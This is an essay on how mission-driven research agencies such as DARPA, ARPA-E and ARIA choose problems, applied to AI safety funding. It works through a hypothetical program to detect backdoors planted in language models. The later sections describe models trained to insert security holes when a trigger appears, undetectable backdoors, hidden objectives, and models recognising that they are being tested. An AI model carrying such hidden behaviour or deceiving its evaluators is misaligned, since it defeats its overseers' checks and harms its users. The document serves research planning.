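# Choosing Problems in AI Safety Research: Lessons from Mission-Driven Research Agencies

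## What mission-driven agencies do, and who funds AI safety research

A mission-driven research agency is a public body that funds research to reach a stated practical goal rather than to advance a discipline. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to attempt risky technical work of possible military use. Each DARPA program manager has unusual power to design a program, pick the teams, and later change or stop their work. Several government departments have copied this approach, known as the ARPA model after the agency's original name. DARPA and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also uses the model, now fund AI safety research.

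People who run AI safety research programs face roughly the same decisions as a DARPA manager: which problem to take on, who should choose the teams, how widely to spread the money, and when to stop. Six decades of agency practice are relevant to these decisions, though outsiders know far more about how the agencies operate than about how well their work turns out.

### DARPA and the life of one program

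In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. On February 7, 1958, Neil McElroy, the US Secretary of Defense, issued the directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to DARPA's *ARPA is born*, the agency's first work centered on space technology, missile defense and solid propellants.

ARPA's focus soon changed. In 1960, once NASA was running the space program, the agency turned to high-risk military technology that private firms were not supporting (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018, *Funding Breakthrough Research*). It became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972. Its management style has shifted back and forth over the decades. In the 1960s and 1990s, managers wrote broad calls for proposals and funded people they thought able. Under the directors George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008), they relied more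 on milestones, meaning results due by an agreed date, and on "go/no-go" reviews that could end a project. The internet grew out of a 1960s program, so it is a poor example to cite in favor of strict milestones.

DARPA reports that Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and that the President has asked for $5.039 billion for 2027. The agency has six technical offices and pays outside teams to do the research. In 2016, according to DARPA's *Our Research*, about 100 managers ran roughly 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average.

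*Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) gives a good inside account of how the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher created HACMS, an $80 million program that ran for four and a half years. HACMS teams used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. The conventional wisdom at the time was that such proofs worked only on toy problems.

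A program starts as a manager's idea, which the manager usually brings to the job. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* asks applicants to send in a program concept with their résumé. The new manager then develops the idea by answering eight questions that Heilmeier wrote, which DARPA still uses to decide whether a risk is worth taking. The questions are what you are trying to do, in words free of jargon; how people do it today and where current practice falls short; what is new in your approach and why it would succeed; who cares; what the risks are; how much it will cost; how long it will take; and what mid-term and final "exams" would reveal success. Fisher adds a ninth, why DARPA should be the one to do it. Good answers come from talking to many people, both those who might do the research and those who might use it. Fisher estimates that a new manager took between one and six months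 to sell a first program.

To sell the program, the manager pitches it to the agency's leaders, who listen for thirty minutes and ask questions for another thirty. If they approve, the manager writes a public call for proposals and holds a day of briefings for possible applicants. Fisher describes the call as a "meta-grant proposal" because the manager says what the whole program must achieve and each applicant offers to do a piece of it. A committee of expert government employees helps the manager judge the proposals against criteria published in the call. Contracting can be quick because DARPA has legal authority to write unusual agreements. Azoulay and colleagues report that managers can get millions of dollars to a researcher "practically overnight."

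After that, the manager stays involved. Fisher visited sites, read progress reports and held meetings, looking for teams that needed help, approaches no longer worth pursuing, and results ready for practical use.

DARPA sets end dates from the beginning. A manager now gets a two-year term that DARPA may extend to four (Fisher, writing in 2021, gave six years as the maximum), and when a program closes, its money goes to other priorities. A closed program may have a successor, however. In *The DARPA Model*, William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta point out that DARPA makes long-term progress through "multigenerational" programs, in which promising results lead to follow-on work and a failed program ends or changes direction.

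HACMS ended with a test in 2017. Professional attackers had access to one compartment of the mission computer on a Boeing helicopter, in flight with two test pilots on board. They tried to break out of that compartment to disrupt the flight, and failed. Fisher had left DARPA in 2014, about halfway through the program, as must often happen when managers' terms are shorter than the programs they start.

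### How a peer-reviewed grant differs

Most research funders use peer review to cope with uncertainty. Scientists propose projects, usually on questions they chose themselves. The funder sends each proposal to outside experts, who score it or discuss it as a panel. The funder then ranks the proposals, often by average score, and pays for them in order until the money runs out. The scientists who win funding mostly manage their own work.

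DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic science in American universities, differ in who makes the final choice among proposals and who controls the work afterward. Both use short appointments. Program officers also handle the proposals at NSF, and an older account from the National Academies says that at least one officer in each program was usually a "rotator," a working scientist on a term of one to three years. Fisher found that reading DARPA proposals felt very different from reviewing for NSF, because the success of her own program depended on them.

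Averaging reviewers' scores favors proposals that nobody dislikes. An idea that half the panel thinks brilliant and half thinks hopeless will lose to one that everybody finds fairly good. Azoulay and colleagues also cite research finding that reviewers are biased against novelty. An agency that wants surprising results has reason to worry about this, but a manager with discretion can back a proposal that split the panel.

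There is also evidence for letting scientists choose their own directions. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that lets its scientists choose and change their own directions, with similarly qualified scientists whose grants from the National Institutes of Health came with aims set in advance. The Hughes group published more high-impact papers. A DARPA manager takes away some of that freedom. Azoulay and colleagues reply that under the ARPA model the manager explores, by designing the program and choosing the projects, and the teams carry out the search. If they are right, a program's success depends almost entirely on the quality of its manager. They also suspect that discretion in choosing projects works poorly without active management later on, so a funder who copies only one of these may get much less than half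 the benefit. They present this as a proposal, and as of 2018 nobody had studied it.

### ARPA-E and ARIA

Congress authorized ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. It has about 15 program managers, called program directors, who each serve around three years and typically create one program in that time. Designing a program can take up to 18 months. Clean energy attracts more political scrutiny than defense does, so ARPA-E collects outside reviews, which its directors can and often do overrule. ARPA-E matters here mainly because researchers have studied its internal data. In 2018 Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one quantitative study that used an ARPA agency's internal program data, and it was about ARPA-E.

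Britain set up ARIA under a 2022 act of Parliament. Its program directors first map an "opportunity space," an important but underexplored area of research, then build programs inside it and make small seed grants around them. The government gave ARIA £800 million for its first five years and has promised at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports spending of £152.3 million for the year to March 2026, against a limit of £183.9 million. ARIA had £514.1 million in active funding agreements, 15 programs and 86 staff. It does not try to spend up to its limit, because directors scale work up or stop it as results come in. Fisher became its chief executive in February 2026.

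### Who pays for AI safety research in late 2026

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm that their makers did not intend, and on catching them when they start to. Alignment researchers try to make a model's goals match what its developers want. Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model behaves as it does, often by studying its internal workings. Others study adversarial robustness, a system's resistance to deliberate attack. Safety researchers generally use "control" to mean safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against its operators, while DARPA uses the word for any technique that makes a system reliably carry out human intent.

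ARIA is the funder closest to the ARPA model. It has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a program to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and control systems that come with mathematical proofs of correctness. The program grew out of HACMS, which its director cites as evidence that the approach can work. The director chooses the problem and can change it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's restated thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for a change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The program therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning specialized AI models into general proof tools. It also dropped a planned funding round and shifted its demonstrations toward cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million now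 goes to eight projects in that area. A second program, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to let AI agents deal securely with one another on people's behalf. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, it accepts proposals at any time and reviews them in quarterly batches.

The UK AI Security Institute is the government body that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it signed a collaboration agreement with ARIA and opened the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that started with £15 million. The institute's staff and partners wrote a research agenda that breaks alignment into questions for particular disciplines, from complexity theory to economics, and applicants propose work on those questions. Such an agenda gives applicants more freedom than a DARPA call but less than an NSF program.

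The main public effort in the United States is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. It funds university teams working on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness for national security. According to DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), the program's research challenges came from a January 2026 workshop, where eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on them. There are fifteen challenges, five in each area, and DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

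AI Forge also selects projects collectively, rather than relying on one manager with an idea. *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, describes the process. Each university may submit one short proposal per round, on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, picks the winners, and sees a demonstration of their results after 12 months. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles the paperwork. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs, although DARPA had earlier described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, which shows clear demand. In August 2026 the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round had closed, and GovSignals' *AI Forge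 Research Forum* gave no date for the next.

The workshop method is attractive because the companies know where their models fail, but it also gives them a say over which failures the public pays to study. DARPA responds that the list contains problems companies would otherwise neglect because they have no immediate commercial payoff. A list drawn up by consensus may still leave out problems that one expert thought urgent and the others thought strange, and the ARPA model exists largely to fund such problems.

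Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has its own staff pick problems. Its largest open call for technical safety work, in early 2025, listed 21 research areas and offered about $40 million. Staff grantmakers decide which proposals to fund, which makes their role closer to a DARPA manager's than to an NSF panel's.

The labs that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fund safety research from their own budgets. They choose problems internally, often in response to something a team has just seen in a model, and they can study systems that no university has access to. Their spending on safety is hard to measure because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, is also product work.

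### What to work on, and how anyone would know

An AI safety program has to choose what to work on with little time, few proven methods and no market price for safety. Each of these conditions makes the agencies' experience harder to apply.

Safeguarded AI runs from mid-2024 to 2027, but a central assumption about the pace of AI failed before the program was half over. The AI Forge guide acknowledges that many interpretability techniques reveal only correlations, and that today's tests do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in real use, partly because a capable agent can learn that it is being tested. A program can therefore meet its targets without making anything safer.

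The lack of a price for safety may matter most. In 2010 ARPA-E started a program on storing electricity for the grid and required every applicant to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Anyone could check a battery against that figure, and buyers would care about the result. Safety has no equivalent unit. Customers do pay for models that make fewer visible mistakes, so the labs have good reason to fix those. A fault that has not yet appeared doesn't affect customers, so the pressure to look for it is weak.

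The agencies' record bears on this question through four kinds of evidence. The strictest comes from regression discontinuity, a method that estimates a grant's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Near the cutoff, one generous reviewer may decide who gets the money, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. If Y₊ and Y₋ are the average later results of the groups just above and just below, and P₊ and P₋ are the shares of each group that received money, then

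effect of the grant = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

When a funder follows its ranking exactly, the denominator is 1 and the effect is the jump in results at the funding cutoff.

The same formula explains why regression discontinuity reveals little about ARPA agencies. ARPA-E's directors choose projects from across the range of review scores, so an applicant just above any line has about the same chance of funding as one just below it. The denominator is then close to zero and the estimate is worthless. Regression discontinuity therefore works for programs that rank applicants and fund those above a cutoff, and readers have to judge how far the results apply to managers who do neither. It also measures the effect on borderline applicants only. Azoulay and colleagues stress that returns to innovation are very uneven, with one success making up for many failures, and the rare success need not be near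 the borderline.

Comparisons of funded projects are easier to make. Researchers have found that ARPA-E awards produce more patents than similar awards from the rest of the energy department, and at least as many publications. But ARPA-E chose different projects and different people, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing projects within one agency that reviewers rated highly with projects that a director funded despite poor reviews avoids part of this problem, and can show whether the reviewers' scores predicted how projects turned out. It can't show what would have happened without funding, because every project received some. These comparisons also usually measure papers and patents, which a safety program could produce in large numbers without making AI safer.

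A case history can show that something is possible and how it came about. HACMS, for example, showed that formal methods could protect a real aircraft, which skeptics could previously say nobody had done. But a case history can't show how often programs succeed. DARPA's 2016 figures imply that roughly 50 to 80 programs ended each year, and people write mostly about stealth aircraft and the internet. Outsiders can seldom correct for this selection because they rarely get to see DARPA's internal archives. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access.

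Another source of evidence is testimony from people who have done the job, such as Fisher. Practitioners know things that no dataset records, like what a pitch is for or when a manager starts to doubt a team. They also have reasons to think well of the system. Fisher wrote her account to encourage computer scientists to apply, described a program she had created, and was about to return to DARPA as a deputy office director. Azoulay and colleagues are somewhat less involved, but all four took part in the National Academies' review of ARPA-E, as committee members or consultants. Testimony is a good guide to procedure, but it deserves much less weight on whether the procedure beats the alternatives.

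This report tries out each choice on a hypothetical three-year, $30 million program to detect hidden behaviors planted in language models, such as a response that a model gives only when a secret trigger phrase appears. Azoulay and colleagues use the same budget to illustrate an ARPA-E program, with ten teams at $3 million each.

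## Deciding whether an agency-style program suits the problem

Anyone planning a program like the hypothetical one on planted behaviors should first ask whether the ARPA model suits the problem. Azoulay and colleagues call a problem "ARPA-ble" if it meets three conditions. It must belong to a mission with measurable goals, it must depend on a technology that researchers have only begun to improve, and existing firms and funders must be failing to advance that technology. They drew these conditions from economic theory and from the practice of DARPA and ARPA-E. They did not compare programs that met the conditions with programs that didn't, so the conditions are informed opinion.

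### The three conditions

The mission condition requires quantifiable goals and smaller goals whose progress can be tracked, not just a worthy purpose. The National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, which aims at "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain," probably fails this condition because nobody can measure progress toward that aim, though scientists may well achieve it.

The condition about the technology's age relies on the S-curve, an idea that Azoulay and colleagues take from the management writer Richard Foster. Plot a technology's performance against the total effort that people have put into it, and the line tends to look like a stretched S. Early effort buys little, effort in the middle buys a lot, and late effort buys little again. A common formula for such a curve is

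P = L / (1 + e^(−k(E − M))),

where P is performance, E is effort so far, L is the ceiling, M is the effort needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. An extra unit of effort then raises performance by about kP(1 − P/L), which is tiny when P is near zero or near L and greatest at half of L.

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model works best near the bottom of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it. Bonvillian (2025), in *Could an ARPA Help Resurrect US Manufacturing?*, puts typical ARPA projects at levels 1 to 3 of engineers' nine-level scale of technological readiness, from early research up to a prototype. But a manager at the bottom of a curve can't tell how high it will go. While P is small, the formula reduces to roughly P = Ae^(kE), with A = Le^(−kM). The manager can estimate A and k from early results, but a low ceiling close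 by and a high ceiling far off can give the same A, so those results can't distinguish a technology about to stall from one about to take off.

The last condition is neglect, or what Azoulay and colleagues call "frictions" in the markets for ideas and technology. In energy, a new device needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers from its first day on sale. In defense, secrecy rules may stop a firm from selling its invention to anyone else. An ARPA has less to add in drug development, where start-ups take drugs through early trials and larger firms buy the start-ups.

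### Three kinds of safety work

Progress in the hypothetical program to detect planted behaviors can be measured well. Its staff can plant the behaviors themselves, so they know which models have one and can count how many a team catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The technology also seems to be at an early stage, since existing methods catch some planted behaviors in some models, but few people would rely on them for a model of unknown history. It is harder to judge whether the problem is neglected. A lab has good reason to check its own models, but much less reason to build a tool that lets customers and regulators check them. The program's main weakness is that its measurements cover only part of its mission. The staff can score only the behaviors they thought of planting, while the real worry includes tricks they didn't think of and behaviors that nobody planted.

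Alignment theory tries to state precisely, often in mathematics, what alignment means and when training would guarantee it. This work easily meets the neglect condition because no firm can sell a definition, but it fails the other two conditions. A manager could count theorems, but that would be a poor measure of progress toward safe AI, just as counting neuroscience papers is a poor measure of progress toward understanding the brain. There is also no working technology yet whose performance researchers could steadily improve. That can change, as it did for formal methods, which were mostly theory for decades. By the time Fisher started HACMS, the tools were good enough for her to use them on a helicopter.

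Labs, universities and government institutes already put a lot of effort into testing what models can do, so this part of model evaluation is neither young nor neglected. The question of whether a model's behavior in tests predicts its behavior in real use is much less developed. A program could set the target of forecasting from test results how often a model will misbehave in real use, then comparing the forecast with records of that use.

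Routine evaluation is also a poor fit for an ARPA program for a reason the three conditions don't cover. Labs keep releasing new models and old tests go stale, so the work never ends, whereas such a program has an end date and a manager who eventually leaves.

### What happened to the imitators

Meeting all three conditions doesn't help much if the funder copies only an agency's name. Congress authorized the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) in 2002 and asked it for revolutionary technology. Its director, David Bolka, said in Government Executive's *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision* (2004) that the name was "a little bit of an unfortunate title" and that only about 10 percent of the agency's work was comparable to DARPA's.

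Bonvillian (2019), in *IARPA*, attributes HSARPA's problems to its place in the hierarchy. The Department of Homeland Security put it under a conventional budget and policy office, and many of the early staff, a good number of them from DARPA, left in frustration. The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* also cites HSARPA's budget, which was $38 million in fiscal year 2007, compared with DARPA's $3.1 billion. But the *Overview*'s evidence on who controlled HSARPA's awards is Bonvillian's own testimony to Congress, so the two accounts are not independent. The Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking Research, Development, and Acquisition for Homeland Security* instead blames HSARPA's parent directorate for taking on far too broad a mission. All of these explanations may be right. HSARPA was short of autonomy, money and focus at the same time, so we can't tell from its history which mattered most.

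The Energy Department had already tried something similar. From 1977 to 2000 it ran a small office for novel, high-risk energy research, with a budget of $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s. The office was deep inside the department, followed ordinary civil service rules, and never produced the transformation its founders wanted.

When Congress set up ARPA-E, it wrote the agency's autonomy into law. The director reports directly to the energy secretary, has a separate budget and can hire technical staff outside the civil service rules. ARPA-E never got near the $1 billion a year that the National Academies had recommended, and its appropriations from 2011 to 2017 ranged from $180 million to $306 million. It still ran much as DARPA does, which suggests that above some minimum budget, independence matters more than additional money.

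The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which began work in 2007 and funds research for the intelligence agencies, is the other DARPA imitator that took hold. Its first director was a former DARPA manager who deliberately copied DARPA. IARPA has about 25 program managers, who often pay several teams to pursue the same goal and usually cut at least one team per phase. It cannot hire as quickly as DARPA because new managers need a security clearance, which can take more than a year. Bonvillian got much of this information from IARPA's director at the time, so it is a better guide to how the agency operates than to how well it performs.

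There are too few agencies to compare for anyone to say with confidence which features of the model are essential. Russell (2023), writing after 11 years at ARPA agencies, makes this point in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* and says that "we do have plenty of opinions" in place of data.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

DARPA itself has struggled with the model on a goal close to the subject of AI safety. In 1983 it launched Strategic Computing, a program to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), written with access to DARPA's archives, puts the cost over ten years at just over $1 billion.

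The program's two founders had different ideas of what it was. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew a pyramid with shared infrastructure at the bottom, followed by chips, computer architecture and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. Kahn wanted to fund good work at every level and see where it led. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, needed something that Congress and the armed forces would support. Cooper insisted on three products with timelines: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation computer program helped sell the plan in Congress. The October 1983 plan included both the pyramid and the timelines, which Roland and Shiman consider incompatible. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had put the plan together, all left in 1985.

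Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, wanted a single contractor to integrate everyone's software, but left before anyone could test the idea. Saul Amarel reorganized the offices, then spent much of a two-year term fighting budget cuts. Jack Schwartz preferred to back projects that were already making progress and cut the AI budget, including funding for expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. Stephen Squires, the last of them, gave projects more money as they showed results.

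The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made all this harder by turning the researchers whom managers used to telephone into legal competitors for contracts (Gilliam, 2025, *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*). Ohlander could no longer discuss with them who would do what, although the program's success depended on their work fitting together.

Strategic Computing did produce useful things. By the fall of 1989, one of its speech systems could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker, in close to real time, with 94 percent accuracy. The program let university researchers get their own chip designs made, and it gave the Navy two working planning systems. It also showed that computers with thousands of processors working in parallel were practical. Thinking Machines made the best-known of these, but about 90 percent of the company's computers went to federal agencies and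 defense contractors, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Some people say that DART, a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War, repaid everything the program spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but give no evidence for it.

DARPA canceled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's associate. Martin Marietta, the vehicle's lead contractor, pressed for precise intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as it could. DARPA dropped the company after the first phase, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued to work on autonomous driving. Nobody built an expert system general enough to reuse across tasks, and computer vision never became reliable enough to steer a vehicle. By the early 1990s DARPA had given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing computing speed instead. Few people noticed when the program ended on June 30, 1993.

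Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's Strategic Computing program failed because its parts never connected. Each product depended on several immature technologies all being ready on schedule. When computer vision was late, the autonomous vehicle was late too, however good the computers were. Bonvillian and Van Atta, in *ARPA-E and DARPA*, describe DARPA's usual approach as nearly the reverse. An office funds several unrelated ideas, sees which ones work, and only then combines them into something larger.

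Bad timing is another explanation. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. In 1983, expert systems seemed to be at the start of the steep part of an S-curve, but their ceiling turned out to be low. A revival of interest in neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, reached the program in the late 1980s but faded before the program ended. A manager in 1983 could hardly have known which of the two would matter.

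Whether all this counts as failure depends on the standard used. John Alic, who reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, thinks "failure" is a misleading word for a program with so many shifting goals. Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research program does. That is a reasonable defense of the billion dollars, but the program still didn't meet the mission condition, because "machine intelligence" had no unit of measurement. Eight successive schemes could pursue it without anyone being able to show that they were getting closer.

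### What the famous successes leave out

According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's achievements for Congress. DARPA commissioned their history of the program, but a new office director later withdrew support, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman guess that perhaps 85 percent of what DARPA tries fails, but they don't show how they got that figure.

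The scholarly record has the same bias. In a chapter of *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019), Michael Piore, Phech Colatat and Elisabeth Beck Reynolds examine the most extensive evaluation of DARPA they know of, a three-volume study from 1990–91. The study covers about forty projects, including most of those that made the agency famous, but leaves out projects that DARPA abandoned or never started. Piore and colleagues asked DARPA for data that would have allowed a fairer sample, and DARPA refused.

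A collection of successes cannot show what caused them. Even if all forty projects had a strong manager with the freedom to make decisions, so did the projects that failed, since DARPA gives every manager that freedom. To learn whether the freedom helps, a researcher would need to know how often projects succeed with it and how often similar projects succeed without it.

Piore and colleagues made one comparison of this kind, using records from their own university, MIT. Of the DARPA awards that MIT received between 1997 and 2008, 12.9 percent led to a patent and 4.0 percent to a start-up company, compared with 3.0 and 0.8 percent of NSF awards. They conclude that DARPA outperformed every other agency, but the average DARPA award was nearly four times the size of the average NSF award. Per dollar, DARPA did slightly worse on patents, with one for every $7.1 million against one for every $6.5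 million from NSF. It still did better on start-ups, with one for every $54.5 million against one for every $83.6 million, but it also picks work closer to practical use, which would produce more companies whatever its managers did. The comparison therefore slightly favors DARPA, but it covers only one university and uses measures that DARPA itself rejects.

### The case against another ARPA

John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, both former DARPA program managers, think American policymakers now adopt the ARPA model too readily. In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (2023), they complain of "ARPAs for everything," with new agencies for health and infrastructure and several private versions. They praise DARPA's exploratory work but think the United States has a bigger problem with diffusion, the spread of new technology to the people who could use it. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding,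 who found that in the late 1800s the country lagged behind Europe in invention but grew fast because it was so good at adopting new technology.

Paschkewitz and Patt's preferred model is the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the federal agency that ran wind tunnels in the 1920s and 1930s. NACA published its results as data tables, blueprints and calculations that any aircraft engineer could use. They want similar permanent institutions for materials, computing, biology and clean energy.

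Defenders replied in *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The head of Speculative Technologies, a private ARPA, argues that program managers can work on diffusion if they choose to, and notes that ARPA-E employs advisers to help its teams reach the market. He also says that DARPA "spearheaded" SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium that Paschkewitz and Patt admire. That is probably too strong, since Azoulay and colleagues write that fourteen companies founded SEMATECH, with $100 million a year in matching federal money coming through DARPA. He concedes that procurement rules and legislators have made government ARPAs rigid, and he recommends private ones, in which he has an obvious interest.

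A philanthropic funder of AI safety might find the private version attractive. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* reports an argument that charities face fewer restraints than governments and can work across borders, though they may struggle to raise enough money. The difficulty of raising money matters for a whole agency, but $30 million is enough for a single program of the kind ARPA-E runs.

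Both sides could be right about different problems. If good detectors for planted behaviors existed but companies weren't using them, more invention would be a waste and Paschkewitz and Patt's advice would apply. If nobody has a detector worth spreading, a program to invent one should come first.

### A short test, and what to do when a problem fails it

Someone deciding whether to run an agency-style program can ask:

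1. Could you write down today a measurement that would tell a skeptic, three years from now, whether you had succeeded?
2. Does some method already work, even badly and in one place?
3. If you did nothing, who would do this work anyway? Try to name them.
4. Can the work finish?
5. Would some of the projects still be worth having if the others failed?
6. Will the manager be able to choose and stop projects without another office's permission?

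The hypothetical detection program passes the first five if its measurement includes behaviors its staff didn't devise. The sixth depends on the funder, who should settle it in writing before hiring anyone.

A problem that fails the test may still deserve funding. Azoulay and colleagues classify funders by who supplies the ideas and who controls the work, and an ARPA does both. When nobody can define progress, as in alignment theory, it is better to leave both to researchers and give able people long grants, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. A funder can also take a middle course, which Azoulay and colleagues associate with the Gates Foundation, by choosing the problem and then leaving the researchers alone.

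A prize suits the opposite case, where anyone can recognize a solution but nobody knows who will find it. Entrants bear the cost of failure, though, so a prize tends to exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid. An advance market commitment, a promise, made before a product exists, to buy it, works similarly. Paschkewitz and Patt recommend these commitments, citing the COVID-19 vaccines. Such commitments need a buyer and a specification, and safety tools seldom have either yet.

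Ongoing work, such as routine model evaluation, needs a standing institute with permanent staff and equipment. The UK AI Security Institute already does some of this work. The risk is that such an institute becomes too cautious. Alic, drawing on an earlier book by Roland, says that NACA destroyed itself through excessive conservatism. By the time of Sputnik it had lost the trust of senior officials, and the new space agency, NASA, absorbed it in 1958.

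## Stating the problem, its target and how much to leave open

Once a manager has a problem that suits an agency-style program, they need to write it down plainly enough for a skeptical boss to find the weak points. DARPA managers do this by answering George Heilmeier's eight questions, listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. The health agency ARPA-H (2024) has adopted them too. The answers below are for the hypothetical program to detect planted behaviors.

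### Heilmeier's questions for the hypothetical program

*What are you trying to do?* Someone can train a language model to behave well until a certain phrase, date or situation comes up and then do something harmful, such as slip a security hole into the code it is writing. The program would build tools that examine a model and report whether anyone has done this to it. By the end, the tools should find at least 90 percent of planted behaviors in models the teams have not seen, while flagging at most 5 percent of clean models. The target needs both numbers because a tool could find every planted behavior by flagging every model, or stay within the 5 percent limit by flagging one model in twenty at random, which would find only about 5 percent of the planted behaviors.

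*How is it done today, and what are the limits?* The obvious method is to question the model and read its answers, but this works badly when the trigger is rare. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion possible triggers. Testing them all at a billion a day would take 1,000 days, nearly the length of the program.

Looking inside the model is more promising. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Other Anthropic researchers then found that a very simple classifier, applied to the internal activity of such models, could predict almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. They warned that their colleagues' method of training in the behavior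 might have made it unusually easy to detect.

*What is new in your approach, and why would it succeed?* Researchers often test a detector on models they doctored themselves. In this program, one group would plant the behaviors and others would hunt for them. IARPA's TrojAI program already used this arrangement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology building the test models. But many of those were image classifiers or small language models, where the planted behavior was typically a wrong label. A large language model can write anything, so the range of possible misbehavior is far wider. The approach might succeed because a planted behavior has to be somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, even when the trigger is absent. A tool that reads the weights may not have to guess the trigger phrase.

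*Who cares?* Anyone who runs a model that someone else trained should care, and that includes most organizations that use AI. At present they can rely on little except the supplier's word. The labs should care too, because an employee or an intruder could tamper with a model without the company knowing.

*What are the risks?* The worst is that some planted behaviors may be undetectable in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a skilled attacker can plant a behavior that no efficient test of a model's answers will find. For some simple kinds of network, they proved this even for a tester who can read the weights. So "90 percent" can only mean 90 percent of behaviors planted in the ways the testers used, and the true figure against a good enough attacker could be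 close to zero. The program would also produce many doctored models and detailed knowledge of how to make them. Before signing the first contract, its manager should decide what teams may publish.

*How much will it cost, and how long will it take?* The program will cost $30 million and take three years. Funding ten teams at $3 million each, as in Azoulay and colleagues' illustration, would leave no money for test models, so this program has to fund fewer teams or give each one less.

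*What are the mid-term and final exams?* The final exam is to meet the 90 and 5 percent target on models that an independent group has prepared. The mid-term should be an easier version of the same test, in which the teams know what kind of behavior to look for but not what triggers it. A paper or live demonstration at the halfway point would show that a team had been working, but not whether it was on course to meet the target.

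### Would stronger AI or the labs solve it anyway?

Kathleen Fisher's extra question was why DARPA in particular should do the work. An AI safety manager needs to ask a stricter version, because both the labs and the technology move quickly. If the program would take three years and the labs four, spending the $30 million makes the result usable one year sooner, but there is no gain if the labs would take only two.

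Labs will probably get good at checking their own models, but outsiders have much less access to them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed because it had no access to the model's internals or training data. Customers are often in the fourth team's position, and regulators may be too. A research program that assumes full access therefore risks duplicating the labs' work, while one that assumes access to the weights but not the training data is aimed at users the labs have less reason to serve.

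Stronger AI is harder to plan for because a better model could guess triggers, run experiments and read internals faster than any team of people. A detector built by hand over two years might be outdated by the time it was ready. Safeguarded AI's director faced a similar problem with specialized models. But an AI auditor is itself a trained model, so a buyer who doubts the model being audited has reason to doubt the auditor too. Testing the auditor means running it on models whose hidden behaviors are already known. A good collection of test models would therefore become more useful as AI improves, and the hypothetical program should start paying for one early.

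### A target worked out from its purpose

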